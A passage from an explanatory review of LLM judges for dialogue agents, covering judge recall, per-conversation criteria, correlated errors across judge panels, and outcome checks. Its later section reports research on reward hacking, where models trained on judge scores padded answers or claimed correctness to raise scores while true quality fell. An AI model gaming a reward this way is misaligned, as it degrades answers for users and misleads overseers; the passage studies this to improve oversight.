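The 0 out of 23 result therefore measures the whole pipeline and can't show how well the judge understood the conversations. Im's result is better evidence of a weakness in judges themselves, because the judge's verdicts in that study were wrong even when it had the policy or full transcript.

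### How far the ordering study generalises

All the data come from one agent, one brand and one judge, which the researchers don't name. A more capable model might have written better notes, but this gate would still not have used them. One analyst found the 23 defects, and no one else has independently labelled those conversations.

The researchers work for the company that built the agent, which gave them access to its internal records, but outsiders had no part in choosing what to study or publish. The findings reflect badly on the company's own gate, so there is no obvious commercial motive to exaggerate them. But they also support the case for the researchers' other testing method.

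The test conversations were generated to include many difficult situations involving diets, cancellations and conflicting times. Conversations with real customers would probably contain fewer failures that span several turns, so a judge that catches problems within a single turn might have higher overall recall in normal use. The researchers had not yet repeated the test on real traffic.

### Other reports from the field

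Few public reports measure how many failures a judge catches in a deployed dialogue system. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, comes close. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts and found six that involved suicide risk or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others.

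With only six cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. The judge's task was also to detect whether a conversation touched on a subject, which is different from deciding whether the chatbot responded well. Still, in a wider audit of 20,000 conversations, its flags helped clinicians find three about self-harm in which neither the chatbot nor its separate safety system had provided crisis resources.

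*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes using an outside model to inspect conversations handled by a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan. A failure counts only after an independent review confirms it. If the confirmations are correct, the confirmed failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate, because some failures may never be confirmed. The paper doesn't report what share of failures is missed.

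On a fixed test, the agent's confirmed failure rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of training on failures the inspection had found. Part of that fall could be because the remaining failures were harder for the inspection to recognise. But customer satisfaction also rose, from 4.6 percentage points below the previous model's to 1.7 points above it, so some of the improvement was probably real.

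Other company studies compare average scores or examine different tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people's scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 telecom and retail conversations. In the telecom conversations, people's scores on two safety measures were about three to six times the judges'. Singh and colleagues interpret this as people recording far more safety events. The judges also scored customers' experience roughly twice as highly as people did. These averages suggest the judges were too lenient, but they don't show which failures the judges missed.

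Judges in business use can also be too harsh, or do well on a narrow task. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a judge of database queries after analysts noticed that it was rejecting plausible queries for bad reasons. It agreed with people barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.04). In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge assessed whether 522 sets of customer-support notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised and were true to the conversations they summarised. On almost every measure, its answers matched an expert auditor's better than the human annotators' did.

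## Experiments that change what the judge is given

A developer whose judge misses failures can rewrite its criteria, give it more information, add more judges or replace the judge model. Each change addresses a different cause. Several experiments have compared judges with and without one of these changes, and others have examined the effects of training a model on the judge's scores.

### A question written for each conversation

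With a general rubric, the judge has to work out what a particular user needed before it can check whether the reply provided it. A person can identify that need in advance. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Each ends with a request that a model can answer well only by using something from earlier. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.

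Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote final replies to conversations, and people graded them. An LLM judge then graded the same replies in two ways. In the baseline, it received the whole conversation and general criteria for that type of test, and it agreed with people on 37.3% of replies. In the other version, the judge answered a yes-or-no question that a person had written for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested recipes contained nuts. It needed only the final reply to answer the question, and agreement rose to 94.0%.

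The baseline is worse than tossing a coin, and the pass rates suggest why. People passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them 77% of the time. To agree on just 37.3%, the baseline judge must have passed most of the bad replies. If it passed all the good ones, its failure recall was

(0.373 − 0.234) / 0.766 ≈ 18%

and even if it failed all the good ones, its recall was below 50%.

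The experiment gave the judge a specific question and also removed the need to search the conversation, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The person who wrote the question had also done the hardest part, connecting the dessert with the allergy. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out conversations whose questions were too difficult for current models, so the 94% applies only to questions they expected a judge could answer.

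A newer test comes closer to isolating the effect of the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of replies, many of them chosen because the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, people wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the replies. The criteria included needs the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

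Most ordinary judges and reward models did no better than guessing on these pairs, and GPT-4o-mini picked the better reply only 40.2% of the time. Judges that first wrote their own criteria reached about 58%. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human criteria than with the models' own. Putting more computation into the models' criteria brought rapidly diminishing gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models check explicit requirements well but have trouble inferring implicit ones, as DeLucia and colleagues' medical judges did.

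*RubricRAG* (2026) gave a model the criteria for similar questions as examples. This made the criteria the model wrote more useful to judges, but they still fell short of those written by humans.

Someone must therefore already know what the user needed. In a fixed set of test conversations, a person can write each question once and reuse it for every new version of the candidate. Trained people took an average of 74 minutes to produce each *MultiChallenge* example, or about 335 hours for the whole set, even when they started from a conversation drafted by models. In live use, nobody has written the question before the user arrives. A prepared question also detects only the failure its author foresaw. A recipe checked only for nuts would pass even if it took three days to make and the user needed it that evening.

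### Several narrow checks instead of one verdict

A judge with the right criteria may still overlook one when it has to reach a single verdict. The clearest test of splitting the verdict into separate ones comes from mathematics. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve problems such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model can give the right answer, 2, without proving it, for instance by trying a few numbers and assuming the pattern continues.

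Five judges graded each solution. One compared the final answer with the correct answer. The other four each looked for a single flaw: generalising from examples, skipping a step, rounding numbers where the proof needs exact values, or making an arithmetic mistake. A solution passed only if all five judges passed it.

On 80 human-labelled solutions, a single judge told to consider all five questions together agreed poorly with the labels. Judges that each considered one question had an average F1 score of 0.93, but that average doesn't measure how often their combined verdict was right.

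The arithmetic judge was the weakest, with 71% accuracy, even though it turned the calculations into Python code and ran them. Running code helps only if the judge picks out the calculation that is wrong. The judge's published scores are consistent with it classifying 47 of 48 solutions correctly in one class and only 10 of 32 in the other. The larger class is probably the solutions with correct arithmetic, because this judge passed 93% of solutions in the main test. If so, it missed about two-thirds of the solutions with arithmetic mistakes.

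Requiring a pass from every judge also makes the combined verdict stricter. If each of five judges wrongly fails 2% of good solutions and their errors are independent, about 10% of good solutions (1 − 0.98⁵) will fail.

Work can also pass every narrow check and still fail overall. Sheng and colleagues chose four flaws that were common in pilot studies, so a proof with some other flaw could pass all their checks. The rubric for the stranded traveller already consisted of four narrow items, and the useless reply passed them all. Dividing those items further would not have helped, because none of them tested whether the traveller now knew how to get on the flight.

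A judge that gives separate scores may not assess each criterion separately either. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judges replaced the stated criteria with their own interpretations and mixed up qualities such as fluency and relevance. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges graded the same items one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. The main findings held either way, including that different judges made the same errors. The content of the criteria may therefore matter more than whether the judge receives them separately.

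### The cart, the database and the outcome

When a judge lacks information, a more direct remedy is to supply it. Mohammadi's judge and Claude Opus 5 both caught far more faults once they had a full record of the agent's work.

The developer of an ordering agent could show the judge the cart before and after each turn. Suppose a customer asks to replace a latte with a tea, and the agent answers "Done!" but adds the tea without removing the latte. The reply looks fine by itself, but the judge could find the mistake by comparing the two carts.

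If the developer knows what the final cart should contain, a program can check it without a judge. The benchmark τ-bench, introduced by Yao, Shinn and colleagues in 2024, works this way. A model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and after the conversation a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom problems in which the customer also has to act, for instance by changing a phone's settings. In Im's study of simulated customer service, such a program caught all 11 forbidden changes, most of which the main judge had passed.

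An outcome check can't distinguish a good reply from a bad one if neither changes the database. The traveller's booking record would be the same whether the assistant recommended updating the app or going to the airport desk. An agent that did nothing would pass every test where the correct outcome was no change, unless the test also checked what the agent told the customer.

The agent can also reach the right outcome in the wrong way. If it issues a refund without checking eligibility and the customer happens to be eligible, the database ends up correct, but the agent could refund an ineligible customer next time. A similar gap appears in the inequality problems, where Grok 3 mini got the right answer to 71.5%, but only 6.0% of its solutions also passed the four checks on its reasoning.

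The expected outcome may be in doubt. The customer who mentioned a dairy allergy and then said to confirm the order anyway got what they asked for, so a comparison of carts would pass the order. But the agent should probably have asked about the latte first.

### Adding more judges

If judges are right more often than not and make independent errors, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Shared errors limit this improvement.

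Suppose each judge catches 70% of failures. In one case, their misses are independent. In the other, every judge misses the same 20% of failures, and each independently catches 87.5% of the rest, which also gives 70% overall. A majority vote would catch the following shares of failures in each case.

| Judges | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
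| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80% |

When one judge misses a failure because the reply looks fine, the others may well miss it too, and extra votes then only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Even when judges' misses are independent, if each judge catches just 20% of failures, a majority of three catches only about 10%. Jain and colleagues therefore let a minority of judges reject a comment.

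The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, measures how much they overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In the shared-blind-spot example it is 0.58. A standard formula converts the average correlation among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine models from seven families were correlated. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the ground truth. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

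The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need human labels to know which judge was best.

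Newer models are more accurate but may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between the replies in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, calculated as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56).

This agrees with an earlier paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), which found that across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. It also found that judges favour candidates that resemble them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate when the same questions were multiple-choice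 (51% against 41%).

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among models from the same developer. But among the newest judges Hossain and colleagues tested, those from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. In Kohli's study, the three highest correlations were between models from different companies.

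Mixing strong judges with weaker ones makes their errors more independent but also adds errors. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On the 400 pairs, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

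These tests used fixed choices, so the exact correlations may differ in open-ended grading of dialogue. A developer can measure them by having the judges grade a sample of dialogue that people have labelled.

### More reasoning or a newer model

Sometimes the judge has the right criterion and all the facts but still reaches the wrong verdict. Longer reasoning or a more capable model could then help.

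The evidence for longer reasoning is mixed. When Kohli told the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. The judges may have made the same mistakes because they reasoned in similar ways. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, high reasoning effort didn't change the main findings.

On the errors that the decision model Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the ordinary LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. The companies' more expensive models repeated those errors too. Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements over how to use a rating scale, because the judges didn't receive the human raters' original instructions.

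Better models help more when the criterion is explicit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had several models check medical answers against detailed criteria and compared their decisions with the majority verdict of three leading models. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly marked a criterion as met in 37.1% of all its decisions, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3%, GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8% and GPT-5 in 4.4%. The strongest models also detected far more planted violations than the weakest on CompliBench, although training brought a small model close to the best.

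A weak judge may also miss a difference in quality that stronger judges agree on. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), strong judges scored research-paper sections written by people higher than sections written by a model, but a weak judge's scores with the same rubrics showed no gap.

Even a better model can't recover a fact missing from its prompt. It may also be too strict, as Im's stronger judge was when given the company's policy. A developer who replaces the judge therefore has to measure both false alarms and failure recall again.

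### When the judge's score becomes the target

Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces several replies and becomes more likely to write ones like those that scored highest.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, a judge decided which ones an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share:

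reward = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The model was trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but had no influence on the training.

With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply, but the score from the three outside judges rose much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In about a fifth, the answer was only on the right topic. Checking each part of a criterion separately might prevent some of the first kind of mistake.

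With GPT-OSS-120B, the training score and the outside judges' score rose together, but the answers got worse in other ways. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared them without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

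The weighting of the criteria may explain this. About 90% of the total weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational because they didn't retrain the model with different criterion weights.

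Language models, not people, rated these answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with experts on another model trained on rubric scores. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons between the trained model and a reference model, with a kappa of 0.44. This agreement is useful, but too low to treat the judges' preferences as equivalent to experts'.

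Other experiments found similar gaps between the training score and a stricter assessment. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge's score kept rising while a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell. *OPD Before RL* (2026) had the judge regrade replies that claimed to be correct, with instructions not to reward such claims and to quote evidence for each criterion. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight replies to a question had received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so training on the rubric score could not favor one reply over another.

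*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging a judge's scores removes most of the noise, and a bias that affects all candidates equally does not change their ranking. In training, however, a reply can score higher either by being better or by appealing more to the judge's bias, and the model learns whichever is easier.

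Suppose 99% of an assistant's replies are plain and have a true quality of 8 out of 10, and the judge scores them correctly. The other 1% are reassuring but less useful. Their true quality is 6, but the judge gives them 9.

| | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 8.01 | 7.98 |
| After training, if every reply is reassuring | 9.00 | 6.00 |

The judge scores the worse kind of reply higher, so training can make every reply that kind. Error rates measured on replies from before training would not reveal this. On those replies, the judge's average is off by only 0.03 points, so it seems good enough for measurement.

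A developer can watch for the problem by having people or a different judge grade new replies throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. At intervals, they had the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the outside judges' score, while the training score kept rising.

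### Which change addresses which cause

The ratings in the last column refer to how well the evidence supports each change as a way to catch more failures.

| Change | Cause it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the particular conversation | The general rubric omits what this user needed | Strong when people write the criteria; weaker when models do |
| Several narrow checks | The judge overlooks one of several requirements | Moderate in mathematics; little direct evidence in dialogue |
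| Records of the agent's actions and the system's state | The judge lacks the facts | Strong for faults that the records reveal |
| Direct check of the outcome | The judge passes a wrong action | Strong when the right outcome is known; no help when a bad reply changes nothing |
| More judges | One judge makes errors that the others don't | Weak, with good evidence that shared errors limit the gain |
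| More reasoning | The judge decides too hastily | Mixed |
| A more capable model | The judge can't apply the criterion | Strong for explicit criteria; mixed for unstated needs |
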